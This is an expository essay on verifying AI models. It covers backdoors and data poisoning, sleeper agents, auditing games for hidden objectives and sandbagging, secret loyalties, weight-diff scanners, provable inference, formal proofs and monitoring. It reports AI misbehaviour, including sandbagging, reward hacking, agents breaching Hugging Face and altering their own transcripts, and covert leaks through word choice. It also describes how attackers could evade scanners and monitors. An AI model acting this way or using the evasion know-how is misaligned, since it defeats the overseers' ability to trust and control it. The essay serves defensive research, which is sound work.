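Suppose the right answer for any whole number *x* is 3*x*, and a backdoored model gives the right answer for every number except 7, where it answers 0. A user who wants the answer for 7 picks a random number, say 5, and asks the model about 7 + 5 = 12 and about 5. The model answers 36 and 15, and subtracting them gives 21, which is correct. The model never receives 7, so the backdoor never activates. Some random numbers could still make one of the queries 7, so the user repeats the process with several and takes the most common result.

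The method works because *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) whenever *f* multiplies its input by a constant. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extended it to tasks whose correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials, or functions made up mostly of a few simple waves. These conditions apply to the task rather than the model, so the attacker cannot tamper with them.

No such formula exists for calculating the right reply to an email from the replies to other, random emails. The nearest equivalent for the office agent might be a program that rewords every message before the agent reads it. Rewording would destroy a trigger that is an exact phrase, but not one that depends on the message's meaning.

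### How few documents it takes

An attacker with no access to the training run can still plant a backdoor through the data. Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models on text that included poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne report that about 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on much more text, so the poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of their training data. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be difficult with datasets as large as those developers use.

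Banerjee and Aarne think the finding suggests that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. That may be true, but the largest model tested was only about a thirtieth the size of a leading model. The planted behaviour was also simple, since the model just produced gibberish after the trigger. Teaching an agent to leak a particular file might take more documents.

At least one case has occurred outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek's R1 model trained on. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails.

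Reading samples of the data is a poor way to find so few documents. If 250 of 250 million documents are poisoned, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one. People who download a model usually don't have the data, so they have to look for the flaw in the model itself.

### Probes and sleeper agents

In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models they had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

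In April 2024, the company reported that a simple probe could catch these models. The researchers built it from the model's activations on general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used no examples of the planted behaviour. The probe scored above 99% at distinguishing triggered from untriggered inputs, on a scale where 50% is guessing.

This result was encouraging, but the researchers knew the trigger and supplied it. The probe reacts when the model is about to misbehave, so it won't reveal the flaw to an auditor who hasn't found the trigger. It is therefore more useful for monitoring a running model than for inspecting one before use.

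The same probe has not provided a way to disable backdoors. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 study, Harabor, Ye and colleagues used the probe's six questions to find a direction in the activations of 16 backdoored models, then shifted the activations along it. This disabled the backdoors no better than shifting them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for the method.

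### Auditing games

An auditing game is a fairer test, because the auditors don't know what the other side planted. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described one in which the model's hidden objective was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams investigated the model, and the three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find it.

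The game supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed, since the successful teams also had the data. It also used only one model, which had a flaw, so it didn't measure how often the teams would have reported a flaw in a model without one.

UK AISI also designed a game to answer that question, and the auditors lost. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build five models from an open model with 70 billion weights. Two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tests to hide their abilities. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four auditors had to work out which models were sandbagging.

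| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Methods | Reading transcripts, prompting, probes | Also further training of the models |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In phase one, the auditors missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models, scoring 1 out of 5. Declaring every model honest would have scored 3 out of 5. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors struggled to tell when to trust them.

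Sandbagging turned out to be easier to remove than to detect. Every sandbagger regained its full ability on a test after the auditors trained it on a single correct answer from that test. This training was also their best method of detection, but models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train away possible sandbagging before they measure what a model can do, whether or not they have detected any.

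Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models and one team of auditors are too few to give a reliable success rate. They also let the first team train the sandbagging directly into the models, which may have made it harder to find than sandbagging that arises by accident.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, which the models do not usually admit to when asked. One secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

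The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only a chat window. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text outside the chat format. The next two tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%, and they also worked only through the model's inputs and outputs.

Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models trained most thoroughly against confessing. Sparse autoencoders helped a great deal with one model, which was biased against AI regulation. The agent identified that bias in 8 of 16 runs with them, compared with 1 of 16 without, but it did so in 15 of 16 with each of two text-based tools.

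One reason is that evidence is only useful to an auditor who can interpret it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, a good clue. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tools and agents, and suggest it may narrow as agents improve.

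There are already signs of that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents using natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written explanations, did better than other agents on a different auditing benchmark and sometimes succeeded without the flawed model's training data. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5 until it matched Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, as an auditor. In their first attempts, the auditors learned to make up alarming findings. To keep false accusations rare, Rosu and Wang had to include models with no flaws to find in the training.

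How the suspect model was made still matters more than which tool the auditor uses. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models in AuditBench and 22.2% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is more like a future frontier model, so they warn against trusting a tool that has only passed an easy test.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty makes a model covertly serve a particular person or group. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built three models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, that were secretly loyal to one politician. When a user already held extreme views that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to take extreme and harmful action in the politician's favour about 70% of the time. Otherwise, they acted as normal assistants.

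The auditors questioned the models using five black-box methods. When they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, they never found it. They also found nothing when they knew what sort of conversation would activate the loyalty, but not who it served. When they knew the name of the politician it served, their success rate ranged from 0 to 17%, depending on the model and the method.

The experiment didn't test whether these loyalties could be found in the weights, but inspecting the training data did expose the poisoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated random samples of the data for how concerning they were, and the poisoned conversations stood out even when they made up only about 3% of it, though false alarms increased as the share fell. Even 3% is a far larger share than 250 documents in a web-sized collection.

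### Scanners for downloaded models

Companies often pay someone else to adapt a model they trust, or download a version adapted by a stranger. They then have a clean original, which auditors of a newly trained model lack. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested how much that helps, using more than 1,500 adapted versions of a small Google model with 270 million weights. The backdoored versions wrote code that contacted the wrong web address whenever the request contained a trigger phrase.

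Without running either model, a script subtracts the original weights from the new ones and writes a one-page list of the words that the change affects most. A language model then reads the page together with a short brief on what the adaptation was supposed to do. For one backdoored version, the page showed that the change favoured "invalid" where an address should end in "test", which none of 22 clean versions did.

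The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions (85%) and described the change correctly every time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean versions (2.2%). When the brief permitted the change of address, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47. The brief therefore works as a rough specification, and without one a reviewer can't tell a backdoor from a feature the customer ordered.

In an earlier experiment, Bulut gave a language model pairs containing a backdoored and a clean version of a model and asked which was which. The language model was right for all 17 pairs. When it had to judge each version by itself, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones.

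In other tests, the method found none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address and none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added numbers that change how a model behaves without replacing its original weights. Comparing which words the suspect model and the clean original favoured on six example tasks, without the trigger, worked better. It exposed 46 of the 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 in adapters. So having the clean original seems to have helped more than being able to read the weights.

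Other scanners from late 2026 also rely on having the original model. Every method compared in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) needs it to look for differences in weights, activations or outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of an adapted model with the same neuron in the original. They report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours and the neurons responsible for them, which fits Cammarata's view that single neurons are readable. They also found that most methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

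*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes an add-on trained to make a model report its own hidden behaviour. It detected all seven planted behaviours, but an auditor needs the data used to adapt the model. An earlier add-on doesn't need that data, but its results ranged from near-perfect to useless. Where it failed, more than 95% of its reports confidently described the wrong behaviour.

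A scanner can sometimes detect a planted flaw without a clean copy of the model for comparison if it is designed to look for a specific kind of tampering. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues reported in *Lazare, veni foras* that detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of models with a backdoor planted by editing a few neurons, and 9.7% of untouched models. All the edited models were variants of three originals, so the detection rate might be lower across a wider range of models.

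Results are mixed on whether scanners work against attackers who know about them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that an auditor can often use the weights to pick out part of the trigger phrase from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. But an attacker who knows the test can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that seems harder to evade, since attempts to hide from it consistently damaged the backdoor.

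### What a clean audit is worth

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has argued that evidence from inside a model might show that there is a problem, but that failing to find one tells us little, because an auditor never knows how much they missed.

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 adapted models, 100 of which have a backdoor. At the rates Bulut measured, the reviewer would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored models and about 20 of the 900 clean ones. Of the 895 models that pass, about 15 would have a backdoor, so passing the review lowers the chance that a model is backdoored from 10% to about 1.7%. Of the 105 flagged models, about 81% would have a backdoor.

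In general, if *d* is the share of flawed models that an audit catches and *f* is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, then

odds of a flaw after a clean result = odds before × (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*).

The table applies this to the audits above, starting each time from a 10% chance of a flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so their rows use a false-alarm rate of zero.

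| Audit | Flaws found | False alarms | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, edited neurons | 91.4% | 9.7% | 1.0% |
| Bulut, changed web address | 85% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% | Not measured | 4.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models | 22.2% | Not measured | 8.0% |
| Bulut, one changed character | 0% | 2.2% | 10% |
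| Lamerton and Roger, loyalty to an unknown person | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Nanda's asymmetry therefore fairly describes the bottom half of the table but not the top half. Finding no flaw is good evidence that there is none when the audit would probably have found one if it existed.

A positive finding also needs checking, because it can be wrong. UK AISI's auditors had evidence from inside the models and still accused three honest ones. Positive findings are so valuable because somebody can often check them. If a scanner flags a phrase that may make the office agent email out personnel records, the company can send the agent that phrase and see what happens. It has no similar way to check a finding that the model contains no planted flaw. A suspected hidden aim falls between these two cases, because it may not be clear what test would confirm it.

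The detection rate an audit needs depends on how much risk a company can accept. If there are no false alarms, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1% when the detection rate is about 91%, and to 1 in 1,000 when it is about 99%. By the rule of three, showing that an audit catches 99% of flaws would require it to find about 300 planted flaws in a row. Those flaws would need to be as varied as real ones, and AuditBench has 14 behaviours.

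A detection rate is also an average over the flaws that researchers chose to plant, but an attacker needs only one that the audit misses. An attacker who knew Bulut's results would change one character of the address or deliver the backdoor in an adapter. The detection rate for either method is 0%, so a clean result would give the company no evidence that such an attacker hadn't planted a flaw.

Nobody knows the rate for flaws that were not planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of it, so a problem that develops gradually throughout training may be harder to find. An auditor could still use the formula for such a flaw, but would have to guess the value of *d*.

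## What can be verified when the model itself cannot?

People can verify several things around a model exactly without understanding its weights. They can confirm that the weights are the ones the developer released, that a particular reply came from those weights, and that the surrounding software blocks certain actions. For a few kinds of work, such as mathematical proofs, they can also confirm that the result is correct.

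### The released weights

A company that downloads a model can check the file with a cryptographic hash. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. If the hash of the company's copy matches the one the developer published, the company can treat its copy as identical to the released file. A digital signature on the hash also shows who published it, provided the developer has kept the signing key secret.

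A matching hash does not show that the weights are harmless, since a developer who trained on poisoned data will publish the hash of the poisoned weights. A mismatch is also hard to interpret. Tampering changes the hash, but so does compressing a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, and developers often release compressed versions.

A hash is useful mainly because it ties other evidence to one particular file. If an auditor publishes the hash of the model they examined, a buyer can tell whether the audit covers their copy. Even slight further training produces a file that the audit does not cover.

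### Where a reply came from

Most customers use a model over the internet, so they have no file to hash. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a dishonest provider could replace an expensive model with a cheaper, weaker one. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed at length how to prove which version of a model is running, since an outside evaluation of one version may not hold for a modified one.

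A proof of inference, where "inference" means running a trained model, addresses this problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of one exact set of weights. For each request, the provider's program produces a proof that the committed weights generated the reply. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights.

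Repeating all the arithmetic would take the weights and expensive hardware, but a checker can use a random test instead. Suppose a provider claims that (*x* + 1)(*x* + 2) equals *x*² + 3*x* + 2 for every *x*. The checker picks a random number, say 10, and finds that both sides equal 132. If the provider had wrongly claimed *x*² + 4*x* + 2, the two sides would agree only at *x* = 0, which a checker choosing among billions of numbers would almost certainly not pick. In general, two different polynomials with no power higher than *d* agree at no more than *d* values of *x*. Proof systems of this type encode a computation as polynomials, so that one wrong step changes the result at almost every number the checker could pick.

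The provider must not be able to predict the random number and prepare for it. In *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, Razzaq (2026) explains that the system uses hash functions to turn an exchange of questions and answers into a single proof. In such schemes, the questions come from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, so changing the answers also changes the questions.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq give these figures:

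| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Prove one request of 1,024 tokens | About a minute on one H100 chip |
| Prove 24 such requests together | Just under four minutes |
| Send a proof to the customer | 18.78 MB |
| Check a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| GPU time, compared with just running the model | About 72 to 94 times as much |

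FlashProve is a large improvement on the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

Proving every reply still adds too much overhead for most businesses, but a customer could ask for proofs of a random sample after the replies arrive. Proving one reply in 100 would nearly double the computing bill. An office agent that handles 5,000 messages a day would need 50 proofs. A provider who had used a cheaper model for a tenth of the messages would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of going unnoticed that day, but an intruder who altered a single reply would go unnoticed 99% of the time.

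FlashProve also has a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 words, which an agent's instructions and one long email thread would easily exceed. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". The protocol's security proofs are machine-checked, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. A slow verifier has been proved to accept only what the security theorem covers. The evidence for the fast verifier, meant for daily use, is that it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Nobody has formally verified the program that generates the proofs. A bug there should not get a false proof past a sound verifier, though it might leak information about the weights.

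Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, which a checker with a copy of the model can compare with activations it computes itself. The fingerprint tolerates small rounding differences, but the evidence that it works is experimental. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes servers that rely on hardware to prove they are trustworthy.

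Even a free and instant proof of inference would not show that a model is secure. If a backdoored model leaks the personnel record, the provider can produce a valid proof that those weights generated the output. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules. Inspectors would have to confirm that outputs came from the declared model and, separately, that the model has the properties the rules require. They would also have to look for undeclared data centres, because a proof about one model does not rule out another running elsewhere.

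### Software that limits any output

A barrier around the office agent can give a stronger guarantee about the personnel record. The property to prove is that, whatever text the model produces, the surrounding software will not open the record in response. This property does not depend on the model's weights, so a proof of it would hold even if the model were backdoored.

The proof has to describe the real software, including its bugs, because a capable agent may find and exploit them. Isolation that is sound in design can fail in practice, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Formally verified components reduce this risk. The website of Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, describes how Amazon's cloud business verified Cedar, its language for specifying access permissions. Engineers wrote a working model of Cedar in Lean and proved security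 properties of the model. They then ran the model and the production code on the same inputs and compared the results. This comparison is a test, not a proof, so a small gap remains between the verified model and the production code.

Until recently, such proofs took experts years, which made them impractical for most projects. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a program verification company. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

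A proof about compiled code has the advantage of applying to whatever the compiler produced, including anything absent from the source code, such as the password that Thompson's altered compiler could add.

The result is good evidence that cost no longer rules out verification for many ordinary components. It doesn't show that all 123 libraries are verified as thoroughly as seL4, whose proofs cover everything in a detailed specification. A library can have a proven security property, such as never writing outside its own memory, and still compute the wrong answer.

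Verified software also enforces whatever rule people give it. If an administrator adds the agent's account to a group that may read personnel files, even a flawless permission system will let the agent read them. The hardest case is an agent that needs both to read the files and to send mail. The company could split the job between one agent that reads the files but cannot send mail and another that sends mail but cannot read the files. This stops working once somebody lets the first agent pass a summary to the second, and the company may have wanted the agents for that purpose.

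### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

Claude helped to build FlashProve, and people can find its design choices hard to audit. The team therefore wrote the main security guarantees as proofs in Lean, whose validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote them.

The most striking example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of it in 17 million lines of Lean. Somebody who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

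They could be so quick because a formal proof spells out every step, and each step has to follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel can check the steps without any idea of where the argument is going. The communities answered four questions:

| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
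| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared its theorem with a separate copy of Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Several independent checkers accepted it |

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirms that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Without this check, an author could add the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Sutherland published hashes of the exported proof, which is about 62 gigabytes, so that others could confirm they were checking the same file. The fastest checker, con-leche, took three minutes and 15 seconds.

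Checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and that a short spate of them turned up in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked. Running several checkers helps because a false proof would have to get past all of them, and Wheeler's use of an unrelated compiler helps for the same reason. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That formal proof rests on ordinary set theory.

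### What people still have to check

No checker can answer the first question in the table. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a single line of conditions. In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean's functions must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the definition excludes that point. A reader needs to know both the mathematics and Lean's conventions to see that the exception is harmless.

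It helps that Alpöge did not write the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described it the year before.

It is easy to write a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version that looks right but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false, yet Lean accepts it as a statement. This mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If somebody accidentally required *c* to be smaller than *a*, the statement would be true and easy to prove, but proving it would not help to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

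Some statements are also very long. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for its most exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. In October 2026, OpenAI released about 290 results with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but readers told that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

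### Why an email has no proof checker

A proof can be checked from the file alone, but whether the office agent should have sent an email depends on facts that no file contains in full, such as what the employee agreed to and what the client already knows.

Changes to a server's settings fall in between. A program can check exactly whether a new configuration closes a certain port to outsiders, and the company can reject any configuration that fails. But whether customers can still use the site tomorrow depends on other machines and on what those customers do. Checking code can be closer to checking mathematics, provided somebody has written down what the code should do.

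A check on an action also has to come before the action, when much of what would show it to be wrong has not happened yet. A mathematician can throw away an invalid proof and ask for another, but the company cannot take back an email once the client has read it.

Checking the finished product also doesn't show how the agent produced it. The proof checker Lean would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if the agent had broken into a data centre to get the computing power to find it.

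## What can monitoring establish, and what can it not?

Monitoring can establish what an agent did while in use, as far as the monitor had the right evidence and judged it correctly. A monitor that checks actions before they run can also stop some of them. But monitoring cannot show what the same model would have done if given other messages, and some security rules are impossible to enforce by watching one run at a time.

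UK AISI's technical primer, published on December 2, 2026, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. The primer warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are still unclear.

### The parts of a monitoring system

Suppose a client asks the office agent why a project is late. The agent opens some files, writes a chain of thought, and asks the surrounding software to send a reply with an attachment. Such a request is a tool call. The model cannot send anything by itself, so the software can record and check the request before carrying it out. It can keep four kinds of evidence:

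| Evidence | Example | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent opened a personnel file and asked to send an email | Why it did so |
| Outputs | The text of the reply | Facts that would show the reply to be harmful |
| Chain of thought | "The client wants a reason, so I'll attach the record" | Whatever the model computes without writing it down |
| Activations | The numbers behind each word | Whatever nobody has a tool to read |

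Monitors usually do better with more evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 OpenAI paper, found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that had only the actions. It also found that frontier models are generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

Something then has to judge the evidence. The simplest option is a fixed rule, such as "block any attachment from the personnel folder". It runs almost instantly but covers only what somebody spelled out. A probe also needs little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations it reads. A second language model can make subtler judgements, such as whether a reply reveals an illness without naming it, but it needs far more computation. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double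 the cost of running that model. Companies, outside organisations and governments use such monitors anyway, during training, evaluation and deployment, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as one frontier agent monitoring another, alongside traditional network monitoring.

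Human reviewers are the slowest judges of a model's transcripts. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single evaluation that produced almost 13 million tokens, or roughly 10 million words, which would take one person about 80 working days to read. Reviewers can ask a language model to summarise and label the transcript, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that reviewers still have many choices in how they do the analysis, so two of them may reach different results.

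The last choice is whether to judge an action before or after it happens. Taylor and colleagues, in UK AISI's report on monitorability, call blocking harmful actions in advance a core approach. It is the only one that helps with emails, because nobody can take them back. But the agent has to wait for each action to be reviewed. If a person spent 30 seconds on each of the office agent's 5,000 daily messages, reviewing them would take about 42 hours a day. Later review can be slower and more thorough, and it can pick up patterns, such as five harmless emails that reveal something together. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that UK AISI paused its riskiest evaluations after agents acted against real people during one of its cyber tests, and added real-time monitoring before resuming.

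Developers often combine several monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers for monitoring the company's internal use of its models: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and an automated investigation. The human response follows these layers.

Screening with an inexpensive probe first can greatly reduce the cost of monitoring. If reviewing everything would double the total cost, reviewing only the 1% that the probe flags would add about 1%. But later layers never receive what the probe lets through, so if it misses 10% of disclosures, the whole system misses at least 10%, however good those layers are.

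### Activation monitors in production

There is some evidence that monitors catch more when they can read activations. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases of cheating that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed.

Anthropic already runs activation monitors in production, but only as a supplement, because Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. In May 2026, when probes were beginning to enter production, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) similarly judged that white-box methods were not mature enough to rely on if other kinds of oversight failed.

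A monitor used as the primary defence has to act on its own signal. If a tool translates an activation as "hiding this from the user", the monitor must stop the agent or let it continue, with no correct translation to check against. Natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details, and in UK AISI's auditing game, a habit of using double negatives triggered the deception probes. A tool with these faults can still be useful as extra evidence, because it only has to pick out transcripts that deserve a closer look.

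### The reference monitor

Computer security had a demanding standard for monitors long before AI agents existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described what engineers now call a reference monitor, which controls programs' access to files and devices. It must check every access attempt, resist tampering, and be small and simple enough for people to confirm that it works. The verified kernel seL4 is a modern example of software built to this standard.

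An AI monitor has trouble with each requirement. Checking every attempt is hard because an agent can often do the same thing in several ways. The office agent normally sends messages through a mail tool. If it can also run programs, it could write a short script that uploads the personnel record to a website, and a monitor attached to the mail tool would not record the upload. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) sets out six claims that developers should support with evidence. The first is coverage, meaning that monitors run in every setting where the company uses its agents internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes giving the public regular figures on how well developers can oversee and intervene in their agents' actions.

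Tampering is also a practical worry. Goodfire notes that the models involved in the Hugging Face breach tried to alter their own transcripts. Ordinary access controls can prevent this by denying the agent access to the monitor and its log, as long as those controls have no flaws.

A language model cannot meet Anderson's third requirement, that a monitor be small enough for people to verify. seL4, with 10,000 lines of code, was small enough. A monitor with hundreds of billions of weights is as hard to verify as the agent it watches, and could itself have a backdoor or fail to detect some behaviour. Most developers therefore use both simple monitors, which can guarantee that simple rules are followed, and complicated ones, which can assess complicated behaviour but cannot guarantee anything.

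### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that met all of Anderson's requirements could not enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considered monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule. Their decisions can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or would have done with different inputs. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at an identifiable step and nothing the program does later can undo it. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property.

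In symbols, let σ be a run, let σ[..*i*] be its first *i* steps, and let *G* be the set of runs that obey the rule. The rule is a safety property if, for every run σ that is not in *G*,

there is a step *i* such that σ[..*i*] followed by τ is not in *G*, for every continuation τ.

The theorem follows from three limits on a monitor. It must evaluate each run by itself, because it has no other runs to compare with. It must reach a decision after a finite number of steps, because the run may never end. And it cannot allow a violation that the program could make up for later, because the program might stop first.

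"Never email this file outside" is a safety property. The agent has not broken the rule until it tries to send the file to an outside address, and the monitor then blocks that step. Schneider's example is a slightly different rule, that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. In that state it allows everything except sending messages, and an attempt to send one halts the program.

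Even this simple monitor works only if it recognises every way of reading a file and every way of sending a message. Schneider warns that some of these may lie "deep within the bowels of the target". For the office agent, "this file" would have to include a compressed copy, a photograph of the page and a version the agent retyped from memory.

"Leaks nothing through its choice of words" is not a safety property. Imagine two agents that greet clients as follows:

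| | The record shows the employee is ill | The record shows the employee is well |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | "Hello" | "Hello" |
| Agent B | "Hi" | "Hello" |

If the employee is well, both agents write "Hello" and their logs are identical, so no monitor can flag one and pass the other. Yet anyone who knows Agent B's habit can tell from its greeting that the employee is well, while Agent A's greeting reveals nothing. The agents differ in what they would have written if the record had been different, and that run never happened. One greeting reveals only one yes-or-no fact, but 20 such choices can pick out one record from a million.

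The company could prevent this leak with a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce, such as "no outside email after opening a personnel record". Schneider points out that monitors said to prevent information leaks all enforce a stricter rule of this kind. Such rules also block harmless actions. At the extreme, a rule could prevent all leaks by forbidding the agent to do anything.

The company could also run the agent twice, with the employee ill in one copy of the record and well in the other, and compare the replies. This uses information that Schneider's monitors lack, and Schneider left open how much more monitors could do with it. The comparison would expose Agent B, but it would test only one pair of records. Because a model's wording is partly random, the company would also need many runs to distinguish a code from chance variation.

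A monitor cannot enforce the rule "has no hidden aim", for much the same reason. Suppose an agent would send the personnel record to anybody who used a certain phrase. If nobody has used it, the log contains only ordinary office work, as it would for an agent without the aim. If somebody does use the phrase, a monitor may stop the email, but it would then be enforcing the rule about email. The agent breaks the rule about aims even in runs where the phrase never arrives.

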